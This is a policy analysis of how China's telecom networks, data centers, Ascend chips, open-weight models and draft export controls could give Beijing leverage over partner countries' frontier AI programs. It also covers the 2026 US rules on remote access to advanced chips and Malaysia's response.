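Access to a network can also be useful for spying, but Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, concludes that public evidence does not settle whether Beijing deliberately uses its companies' expansion to collect foreign data. If Beijing does, it has a reason to keep the networks running, which makes a threat to withdraw support less believable.

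Huawei has 31 percent of the world market for telecommunications equipment and ZTE 11 percent, compared with 15 percent for Nokia and 13 percent for Ericsson. These figures include China's home market, so the Chinese companies' share abroad is probably smaller. By 2025 only 17 countries had fully banned Huawei or ZTE from their 5G networks. Chilukuri and Scanlon estimate that choosing a supplier can commit a country to that supplier for a decade or more, partly because equipment is expensive to replace.

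### How much of Africa's 4G Huawei built

Writers on China in Africa often repeat that Huawei built about 70 percent of the continent's 4G networks. The Cairo Review gives no source for the figure. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, calls it an estimate and attributes it to two earlier works. Neither explains what the 70 percent measures, and its origin is unclear. It could be a share of base stations, contracts, operators or people covered, and these shares would differ, especially because many operators buy from more than one supplier. The year also matters, because African operators are still building 4G.

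Evidence from individual countries makes Huawei's lead plausible. In Nigeria, Africa's largest telecommunications market, Huawei and ZTE together supply around 90 percent of network infrastructure, according to The Cairo Review. South Africa's three largest operators chose Huawei in 2022 to lead their 5G construction. Huawei seems to be Africa's largest supplier of mobile networks, probably by a wide margin, but the 70 percent figure is too uncertain to use in calculating China's leverage.

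### What the networks mean for AI

Africa has 18 percent of the world's population but less than 1 percent of its data center capacity, according to Gorsky. A clerk in Lusaka who asks a chatbot a question is therefore probably using a computer on another continent, reached through a mobile network and an undersea cable. A government that lost its main cables would lose most of its access to foreign models and cloud services.

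Training a model, by contrast, requires little outside bandwidth, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside a data center. The developer needs an outside connection mainly to bring in data. Suppose the data for a large language model takes up 60 terabytes, or 480 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would deliver it in a little over 13 hours, and a single pair of fibers in the PEACE cable has 1,600 times that capacity. Even a satellite link of 100 megabits per second would deliver the data in about eight weeks, and the developer could also fly it in on hard drives.

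Withdrawing the networks would do more harm to the general public than to an AI program. When a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's cable, the country's cash machines stopped working. Two cable cuts in February 2023 disconnected the 14,000 residents of Taiwan's Matsu islands from the internet. A similar outage in a country with an AI program would disrupt banks, hospitals and shops, but a program with its own chips and electricity could continue training on data it already held. The disruption to the program would be greater if it rented computers abroad or sold AI services to foreign customers, though a modest backup connection would meet many of its needs.

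A new cable has a different drawback as a reward for restraint, because it would make the country more attractive for AI data centers. A government that accepted one in return for staying out of frontier AI might then find its promise harder to keep. Mauldin expects that large AI data centers may require cables to places that now have poor connections or none. Stavian, a Vietnamese company helping to develop MViSTA, already plans a data center campus linked to that cable.

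## Data centers and cloud services

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Operators measure its size by how much electricity it can draw, in megawatts, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. Chinese companies abroad build data centers for governments as contractors, rent out computing to local customers as cloud companies, and do their own AI work in data centers as tenants. The host government has a lot of control in the first case and very little in the last.

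| | Government data center | Commercial cloud region | Rented AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Konza in Kenya, Diamniadio in Senegal | Alibaba Cloud in Johor, Malaysia | Nvidia chips in Johor, reportedly run for Alibaba |
| Who owns the building | The host government | The cloud company or its landlord | A data center company |
| Who runs the machines | A government agency | The cloud company | A company that rents out AI chips |
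| Who holds the data | The government agency | The cloud company, for its customers | The foreign tenant |
| Who uses the compute | Ministries and local customers | Any business or agency that pays | The foreign tenant |

### Data centers built for governments

Kenya and Senegal each borrowed from a Chinese state bank for their data centers at Konza and Diamniadio, respectively. Once the contractor hands over such a center, the government owns the building and the machines, a public agency runs them, and ministries keep their records there. The government decides who may use the compute, and it would not need a Chinese company's permission to train an AI model there.

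The contractor is then in roughly the same position as a mobile equipment maker after a sale, but it should be easier to replace because ordinary servers from different makers can work side by side. The software that divides the machines among users is harder to replace, since every ministry's applications run on it.

However, a center like this contains little that matters for frontier AI. The Konza contract includes virtual desktops, which are office computers whose processing happens in the data center. They need storage and ordinary processors, not AI accelerators. Kenya may also give up some control of the center if it finds the private operator it is looking for.

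### Chinese cloud regions

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider offers as a single location. Alibaba Cloud has had one in Kuala Lumpur since October 2017. In June 2026 it opened another in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, with two data centers meant partly to serve demand that Singapore cannot meet, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026). The Russian trade site ServerNews reported in *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) that by late November the company had added a third data center in Johor, its sixth in Malaysia. Huawei and Tencent also sell cloud services through regions. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

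The cloud company owns the machines and owns or leases the building. A customer such as a bank or a ministry opens an account and pays for the computing and storage it uses. The customer's data stays on machines in Malaysia, which helps meet any legal requirement to keep it there, but a Chinese company runs those machines, and Chinese law gives Beijing access to the company's data. Customers can encrypt the files they store, but their software generally has to decrypt the files to work on them.

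The host government can tax a cloud region, regulate it, or refuse it land and electricity, but it can't log in and reassign the chips to a national AI project. If the government needs more compute, it has to rent that compute from the provider like any other customer, and the provider may decline.

### The building boom in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects that could together draw about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). That is far above the country's current capacity. Only 55 of the 117 were operating in November (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). Some operators reserve more electricity than they will need, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment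 in data centers and cloud computing, 35 percent of all the investment it approved. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data center investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

Thailand has a pipeline of data center projects worth 750 billion baht, or more than $20 billion, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). Indonesia, China and Malaysia are among the countries that have led Asia's growth in new data centers since 2020, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, a study by Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026) for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private investment arm. But among developing countries, Malaysia, India and Brazil have attracted the most foreign investment, so Indonesia's centers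 are probably smaller on average or more often domestically financed.

Between 32 and 63 percent of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has links to China, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). The range probably depends on what counts as a link, since a center can have a Chinese tenant without a Chinese owner. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had set aside half of their future capacity for Chinese clients, which would fit the estimate. American investors are at least as important. Malaysia approved about RM60 billion of American investment across all industries in those nine months, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

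Africa and Latin America have attracted much less foreign investment in data centers than East Asia. According to Aykut and colleagues, companies announced $244 billion of it for East Asia and the Pacific (which includes rich countries such as Japan) between 2016 and September 2025, $49 billion for Latin America and the Caribbean, and $33 billion for Africa. Only $4 billion of Africa's total came from East Asia and the Pacific, half as much as came from companies in other African countries. Chinese companies in Africa seem to have worked mostly as contractors for governments that borrowed, and seldom as investors.

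Brazil is becoming an exception. Chinese companies announced about $54 billion of data center investment abroad in 2025, including $41 billion for Brazil. Up to September, companies from all of East Asia and the Pacific had announced only $6 billion for all of Latin America, so almost all of the investment in Brazil must have been announced in the last months of the year. Large projects take several years to build, and companies may still delay or abandon some of them.

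### Alibaba's rented chips in Johor

Chinese AI developers rent computing power abroad because the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. Typically one company owns the building and supplies power and cooling, while another buys the chips, installs them there and rents them out. The developer, which may have no staff in the country, uploads its data over the internet and trains or runs its models remotely.

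The best-documented case is in Johor. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs, says data centres unaffected* (2026) reports that YTL Power denies helping China obtain the chips and says it follows Malaysian law and American trade controls. Speedmatrix is a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

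Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed, show $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that the total covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025, so it may count some money twice and is probably more than the chips cost. Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. Deposits of that size suggest Alibaba was helping to finance the machines as well as renting them. US officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China. The company denies breaking the rules.

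Malaysia supplies such a site with land, electricity and water. Aykut and colleagues note that large data centers can use billions of liters of water a year, and that a country whose grid does not keep up with demand risks blackouts and higher prices for households. In return Malaysia gets investment, construction work and tax revenue, but it has no right to use the chips.

Malaysia's government may not know how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI accelerator that Nvidia makes, are in the country's data centers. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12, 2026 that the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Companies planning a new one would have to disclose who would operate it and how many GPUs they would bring in. Without that information,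 a government can hardly promise that nobody will train a frontier model in its country.

Beijing might not want such a promise from Malaysia. Applying it to foreign tenants would shut Chinese developers out of some of the best chips available to them, while exempting those tenants would leave much of Malaysia's large-scale AI work unrestricted.

### The American rules of May and November 2026

Until 2026 a Chinese company could get around the chip restrictions by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips, or by renting chips that someone else had bought. The US Commerce Department dealt with purchases first, issuing guidance on May 31 on selling advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The seller needs an American license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country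 such as Malaysia. The guidance applied to future purchases, and existing data centers could continue operating, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* Experts still worried that Chinese companies would buy through front companies whose owners were hard to identify.

Renting computing power remained legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014, well before anyone was renting out thousands of AI accelerators at a time.

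The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides each application individually. If a center starts serving such customers only after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or they may be unable to get more chips.

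"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, which would draw a little over one megawatt with their servers and cooling. The average project on Malaysia's list could draw about 200 megawatts. The bureau adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several small sites.

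The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The rule's remote-access section exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, so a Chinese shopping app can keep running its own in Johor. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

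### How Malaysia and its neighbors responded

Malaysia accepted the rule almost immediately. On November 18 Johari said that data centers should comply because the chips were strategic assets, and that he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. On November 12 he had said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, because he could not see which law would apply, but by November 18 the government was investigating it.

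The United States then put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Alibaba's Apex and four other companies on its trade blacklist. On November 24 Malaysia said it would advise every data center operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Speedmatrix soon afterwards, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

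Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed. In Thailand, the central bank expected the rule to have a limited effect, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). An industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expected delays for projects that depend on Chinese tenants, higher costs for checking who customers really are, and an advantage for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Both could be right, because the bank was considering the whole economy and the source only one industry.

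Investors in Malaysia have become more selective. The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never materialize. That is one person's guess, and others in the industry pointed out that many data centers also serve social media and online shopping, which the rule affects less.

Southeast Asian governments have tried to do business with both China and the United States. Lee's *China’s Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a Google-sponsored brief for the Hudson Institute, argues that most of them consider it too risky to align firmly with either. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, describes this neutrality as part of the region's appeal, because data centres there could serve Chinese demand with American chips. Malaysia has remained neutral. It acted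 against seven companies, while Alibaba continued to expand its cloud region in Johor.

Washington's leverage over Malaysia came from chips that data center operators there want to keep buying. Washington used it to persuade the government to act against foreign tenants within two weeks, faster than any lender could expect from a clause in a 20-year loan. But Malaysia had little attachment to Megaspeed, so the episode is weak evidence that the same pressure would make a government give up its own AI program.

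### Ending a service and disabling a machine

A data center landlord can end a tenant's lease and turn off the power. A cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes. A company that has sold its machines can stop supporting them, but that takes effect slowly. It could also hide a remote off switch in the machines, although other customers would stop buying from it if anyone found the switch.

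A cloud company also meters each customer's use for billing, so its records would show if a customer kept thousands of accelerators busy for weeks, a typical sign of a large training run. A lender that wanted to pay for restraint would therefore do better to offer credit on a Chinese cloud than a finished data center. The provider could grant the credit month by month, check for large training runs, and cut it off if the government broke its promise.

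The method has limits. The provider would not see a training run on another company's machines. A careful government would keep copies of its data with a second provider, so losing the first would be expensive but bearable. Monthly credit is also worth less to a government that wants control over its own records, which was one attraction of owning a data center.

China would also have to be sure it could deliver the service. If the cloud service ran on Nvidia chips, an American licensing decision could interrupt it, and the host would lose its reward even if it had kept its promise. To avoid that risk, Chinese cloud companies would need enough Chinese-made accelerators, and ServerNews reports that Alibaba is already betting on replacing foreign AI chips.

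## The AI chips and models China can supply abroad

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading AI accelerators. A government that accepted Chinese chips in return for restraint on frontier AI would probably receive Ascends, or access to a Chinese cloud that runs on them.

### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

The Ascend 910C, which Huawei has sold in quantity since 2025, combines two processors in one package. It can perform about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in training. A 2025 paper by Huawei engineers gives a figure of 752 trillion. Memory speed also matters, because a model must repeatedly read its parameters, the numbers set during training, from memory as it generates an answer.

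| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 1,500 (whole numbers only) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Not stated | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB per second |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |
| Nvidia Blackwell, as in the GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 GB | 8 TB per second |

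The 910C is therefore somewhat slower than Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, and less than a third as fast as a Blackwell. Huawei's newer 950 series does not close the gap. Its total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, is about 8,000, compared with about 12,500 for the 910C. Its advantages are low-precision formats that the 910C lacks, faster connections between chips, and memory that Huawei designed itself. The first version, the 950PR, went on sale in China in March 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance are among the buyers, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). Huawei scheduled the training version, the 950DT, for the last quarter of 2026.

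The Ascend 960 should be a bigger step. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by three quarters. It will go on sale in 2027 but still trail Nvidia's best chips, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its memory bandwidth will be 9.6 terabytes per second, compared with the 22 Nvidia has announced for its next generation, Rubin.

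Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. One of its systems joins 384 910Cs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. It performs about 300 quadrillion operations per second, well above the 180 quadrillion of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts and Nvidia's 145, so Huawei's needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. China has plenty of electricity, but many of its partners don't. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Huawei showed a larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in Shanghai in July. It is designed to link 8,192 950DT chips across about 1,000 square meters of floor.

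Software is a further obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and programs that rely on it directly need changes before they run on an Ascend. Huawei offers an equivalent, CANN, and a framework for building models called MindSpore. Fewer engineers know them, so a partner country with a small AI workforce would probably need Huawei's help for some time. Adapting software to Chinese chips is getting easier, at least for popular models. *BIS新规封堵云端算力 国产算力链加速替代* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, cites brokers' reports that developers now adapt new open models to these chips within days.

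### How many chips China could spare

Huawei does not publish its Ascend production, and outside estimates differ. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. By November 2026 Huawei had more than 750 of its 384-chip systems in commercial use, according to 中财网. Those systems would contain at least 288,000 chips, not counting chips in smaller servers, so annual production in the hundreds of thousands seems about right.

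Chinese customers want more than that. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. The market researcher IDC put Huawei's share of China's accelerator market at 28 percent in the first half of 2026. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

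Demand at home is also likely to grow. Guangdong province aims to have 1,000 quintillion operations per second of computing capacity by 2028 and will favor Chinese chips, 中财网 reports. If that target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.3 million 910Cs, more than two years of the production Bloomberg described, although part of the capacity already exists. The American limit on renting chips abroad will presumably lead some large Chinese developers to turn to Huawei as well. 财新网's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) describes the permitted amount as negligible for a developer that needs 10,000 chips.

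There seems to be no published figure for Ascend exports. They are probably small, but a gift to a partner government would not have to be large. If production is 600,000 chips a year, a cluster of 3,000 would take half a percent of it, which Beijing could surely spare. A cluster of 100,000, closer to what leading developers use, would take a sixth of the year's production away from Chinese companies that are already short of chips.

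Huawei is nevertheless looking for foreign customers and has explored Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to The Straits Times. Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, told Patrick that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascends there. Those chips would stay in Huawei's own cloud. Chen gave no timeline and said deployment was "still in the early stages" even in China.

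Buyers also have to consider US export controls. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using the 910C could violate them, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chip with restricted American technology. A government that also wants Nvidia chips may decide that a few thousand Ascends are not worth the risk.

### What a partner could train on them

Developers measure training runs by total operations, and one common threshold for a very large run is 10^26. At full speed, a 910C would perform 6.7 × 10^19 operations per day. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 35 percent of full speed is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, each chip would perform 2.36 × 10^19 operations per day, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 4.2 million chip-days. A cluster of 3,000 chips, roughly the number in a 2025 Malaysian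 plan, would need almost four years.

| Number of 910C chips | 3.3 × 10^24 operations (DeepSeek-V3) | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 47 days | 141 days | 3.9 years |
| 8,192 | 17 days | 52 days | 1.4 years |
| 10,000 | 14 days | 42 days | 1.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.4 days | 4 days | 6 weeks |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in total. A partner with 3,000 Ascend chips and a capable team could repeat that training run, one of the best of two years ago, in under two months.

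The efficiency assumption matters less than it might seem, because 3,000 chips would need about 17 months to reach 10^26 operations even if every step ran at 98 percent hardware utilization. 中财网 reports utilization above that level after a DeepSeek optimization, but the optimization speeds up only one step of the calculation, so the figure is weak evidence about a whole training run. Training on thousands of Ascends is at least possible. 中财网 reports that China Telecom, a state-owned operator, has trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of the 910C chips.

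The threshold is a bigger problem for this calculation, because a model can advance the frontier without reaching it. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. He does not say how much less each one took. If a model took 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, the cluster of 3,000 could train it in 14 months instead of almost four years, and a cluster of 10,000 could train it in about four months.

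This doesn't put a partner with 3,000 chips within reach of the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and companies such as Anthropic keep their best ones secret. A partner following published methods would get a much weaker model from the same number of operations. A developer also needs computing power for the experiments that lead to a good training run and for the runs that fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

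Kaplan's figures do matter for how a promise is worded. An agreement that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some of the best in the world. Its drafters would need either a lower limit that kept falling as algorithms improved or a separate test of what a model can do.

### Models a partner can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A ministry that runs the model itself can keep its documents in the country and train the model further on local languages or laws, and the developer cannot switch the model off.

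Even a very large model needs only a few servers to run. The Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Ng and Chan. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Eleven 910C chips have just enough memory to hold them, and two ordinary eight-chip servers leave room for users' questions and documents. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fit on one such server. The 3,000 chips that would take years to complete a frontier training run could hold more than 180 copies of Kimi K3 and serve a large part of a government.

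The best downloadable models are now quite close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores, which may not reflect how well a model handles Swahili or Kenyan tax law, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, a country that trained its own model on 3,000 Ascends would probably get a worse one than it could download for free.

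That weakens one of the main reasons to train a model. Some governments will still want their own for prestige, military use or to build local expertise, but a finance minister looking at the costs may well decide that a downloaded model is enough. China could therefore discourage frontier AI projects in partner countries without asking them for anything.

An open-weight model, however, is nearly useless as an inducement for restraint. A government can download it without promising anything, and China can't take it back if the government breaks a promise. Beijing could instead attach conditions to the servers, the engineers who install the model and the work of adapting it to local languages, all of which a partner may need more than the model itself.

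The promise would also achieve less than it once might have, because a government that never trains a model can now run one that is three months behind the frontier and adapt it for purposes that could include hacking or surveillance. People who want restraint because they fear dangerous capabilities would need rules on using models as well as training them.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing has begun to limit what its companies may export. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a license for the other 26. The public could comment until November 15, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries do not seem to have issued a final list by early December,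 but since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

The draft does not name any models. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, a model's core technology would become a restricted export if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) confirms the parameter threshold and notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed it. The ranking test could cover a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, which is sensible given Kaplan's figures.

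Much depends on how a foreign customer would use the technology.

| What a partner might want | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| A model whose parameters are already public | Not covered |
| Finished AI chips | Not covered |
| A restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic license or similar easing |
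| A restricted, unpublished model on the host government's machines | License required |
| A complete computing center with 10,000 or more accelerators | License required |
| Core technology of a large model trained on China's most sensitive national data | Banned |

According to 荣, the draft export controls restrict chip designs that use manufacturing processes of 14 nanometers or below, but not finished chips, so a partner could buy Ascend chips but would have trouble getting help to make its own. 荣 also reports that the draft covers methods that let a very large cluster work as one machine, such as fast connections and ways to continue training after a chip fails. A Chinese company would need a license to build such a computing center for a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia. It could qualify for automatic licensing if it built and ran the center for itself, according to Yicai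 Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The draft would therefore give Chinese companies a reason to rent out computing abroad instead of handing it over. The rule would not affect government data centers like Konza's, which are far too small. A partner that wanted to own 10,000 Ascends in a working cluster would need Beijing's approval. It might get around the rule by buying the chips separately and linking them itself, but that is difficult without Huawei's engineers.

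Foreign access to future open-weight models is less certain than the exemption for published ones suggests. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, which is granted more or less on filing. Developers would still have to tell the government before a release, which gives officials a chance to object. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

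### Controls on engineers and training courses

China's State Council issued new rules on outbound investment that took effect on July 1, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) explains that under Article 13, sending engineers abroad or training foreigners can count as exporting restricted technology, in which case it requires approval. Earlier rules focused on formal transfers such as patents, licenses and source code. The authorities can also review outbound investments for security risks, including later sales of businesses already abroad. Investors who break the rules may have to pay up to 1 percent of the investment, sell the assets or stop investing abroad for up to three years.

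A buyer of 10,000 chips needs people who know how to keep them working together for months, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. A course on running a very large training cluster might need government approval once the export catalog is final. How strictly officials will apply this requirement is unclear, because the detailed rules on security reviews had not appeared when Morrison Foerster wrote in June. Huawei could still teach a Kenyan civil servant to use a chatbot, and Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses.

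Beijing has shown that it will block a foreign deal for a Chinese AI company. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, according to 荣. In August Manus said it had abandoned the deal. The buyer was American, so officials may treat a request from Pakistan or Egypt differently.

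### Withholding as an alternative to payment

China can give a partner the use of good AI fairly cheaply. The models are often free, a few hundred chips can run them for many offices, and access over the internet falls outside the draft controls. But the means to build frontier AI are scarce even in China, and Beijing is starting to require licenses for the most important ones. If Beijing wanted partners to stay out of frontier AI, it could refuse the licenses instead of paying for a promise of restraint and checking whether they kept it.

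But refusing to supply chips only works on countries that have no other supplier. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford large numbers of American chips if Washington lets them buy. A refusal would often make no difference to poorer countries, since they could not have paid for 10,000 accelerators anyway. It would matter most to the few countries that have money and electricity but poor relations with the United States.

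The commerce ministry gives national security and the risk of humans losing control of AI as reasons for the draft rules, and it promises to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities. It has not said that it wants partner countries to stay out of frontier AI. American chip controls have had a similar effect on third countries, even though those countries made no promise of restraint, so the ministry's intent is hard to judge from the rules alone.

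One part of the draft policy does favor particular partners. According to Xinhua, the ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint training, technology sharing and rule-making. The benefit depends on membership, and the ministry mentioned no limit on what members may train. It also did not explain which licenses would become easier to get.

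A license could include such a limit. Beijing might approve a center of 10,000 Ascend chips on condition that a Chinese company runs it, or that the host reports every training run above an agreed size. If a Chinese company ran the center, its engineers would be on site to notice a violation, and the host would depend on them for repairs. Published accounts of the draft describe no such conditions.

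## How dependence forms and how host governments limit it

A government that owns a Chinese-built network may prefer to buy its next data center from the same supplier, even though it is free to choose another, because new equipment has to work with the old and the government's engineers already know that supplier's tools. If changing supplier costs more than the government would gain from a better alternative, it is locked in. How firmly it is locked in depends heavily on which part of the system it wants to replace.

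### Lock-in from the network to the staff

Thibaut argues that lock-in to China's technology stack, the layers of a digital system that work together, is cumulative. A Chinese cloud is easier to connect to a network that is already Chinese, and officials can often buy both in one deal. Each addition makes the whole system harder to replace. Technical standards strengthen the effect, since rivals have to adapt their products if local systems follow Chinese specifications. By 2025 China had reportedly signed 108 agreements on standards with 65 national, regional and institutional partners.

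| Layer | What the purchase makes cheaper next | What becomes costly to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | 5G equipment from the same maker on the same masts | The core network and its software |
| Data center | More servers and cloud services under the same management software | The software that divides the machines among ministries |
| AI chips | More chips of the same make | Code written for those chips |
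| Applications | Further services on the same cloud | Programs that rely on one cloud's special features |
| Models | Adapting the same model to new tasks | Very little |
| Trained staff | Anything else from the same supplier | Years of experience with its products |

An operator with Huawei 4G equipment can often add Huawei's 5G to the same sites and keep the same maintenance crews. Switching to a rival would mean replacing more of the existing equipment. The core network is even harder to replace. It holds every subscriber's record and connects to billing systems and foreign operators, so an operator changing suppliers has to run the old and new cores side by side while it moves customers in batches.

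The first purchase is easy to justify on price. Thibaut reports that Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia commonly have list prices 20 to 40 percent below American ones. A data center's management software is harder to replace than its servers, which wear out after several years and so give the owner a regular chance to switch suppliers.

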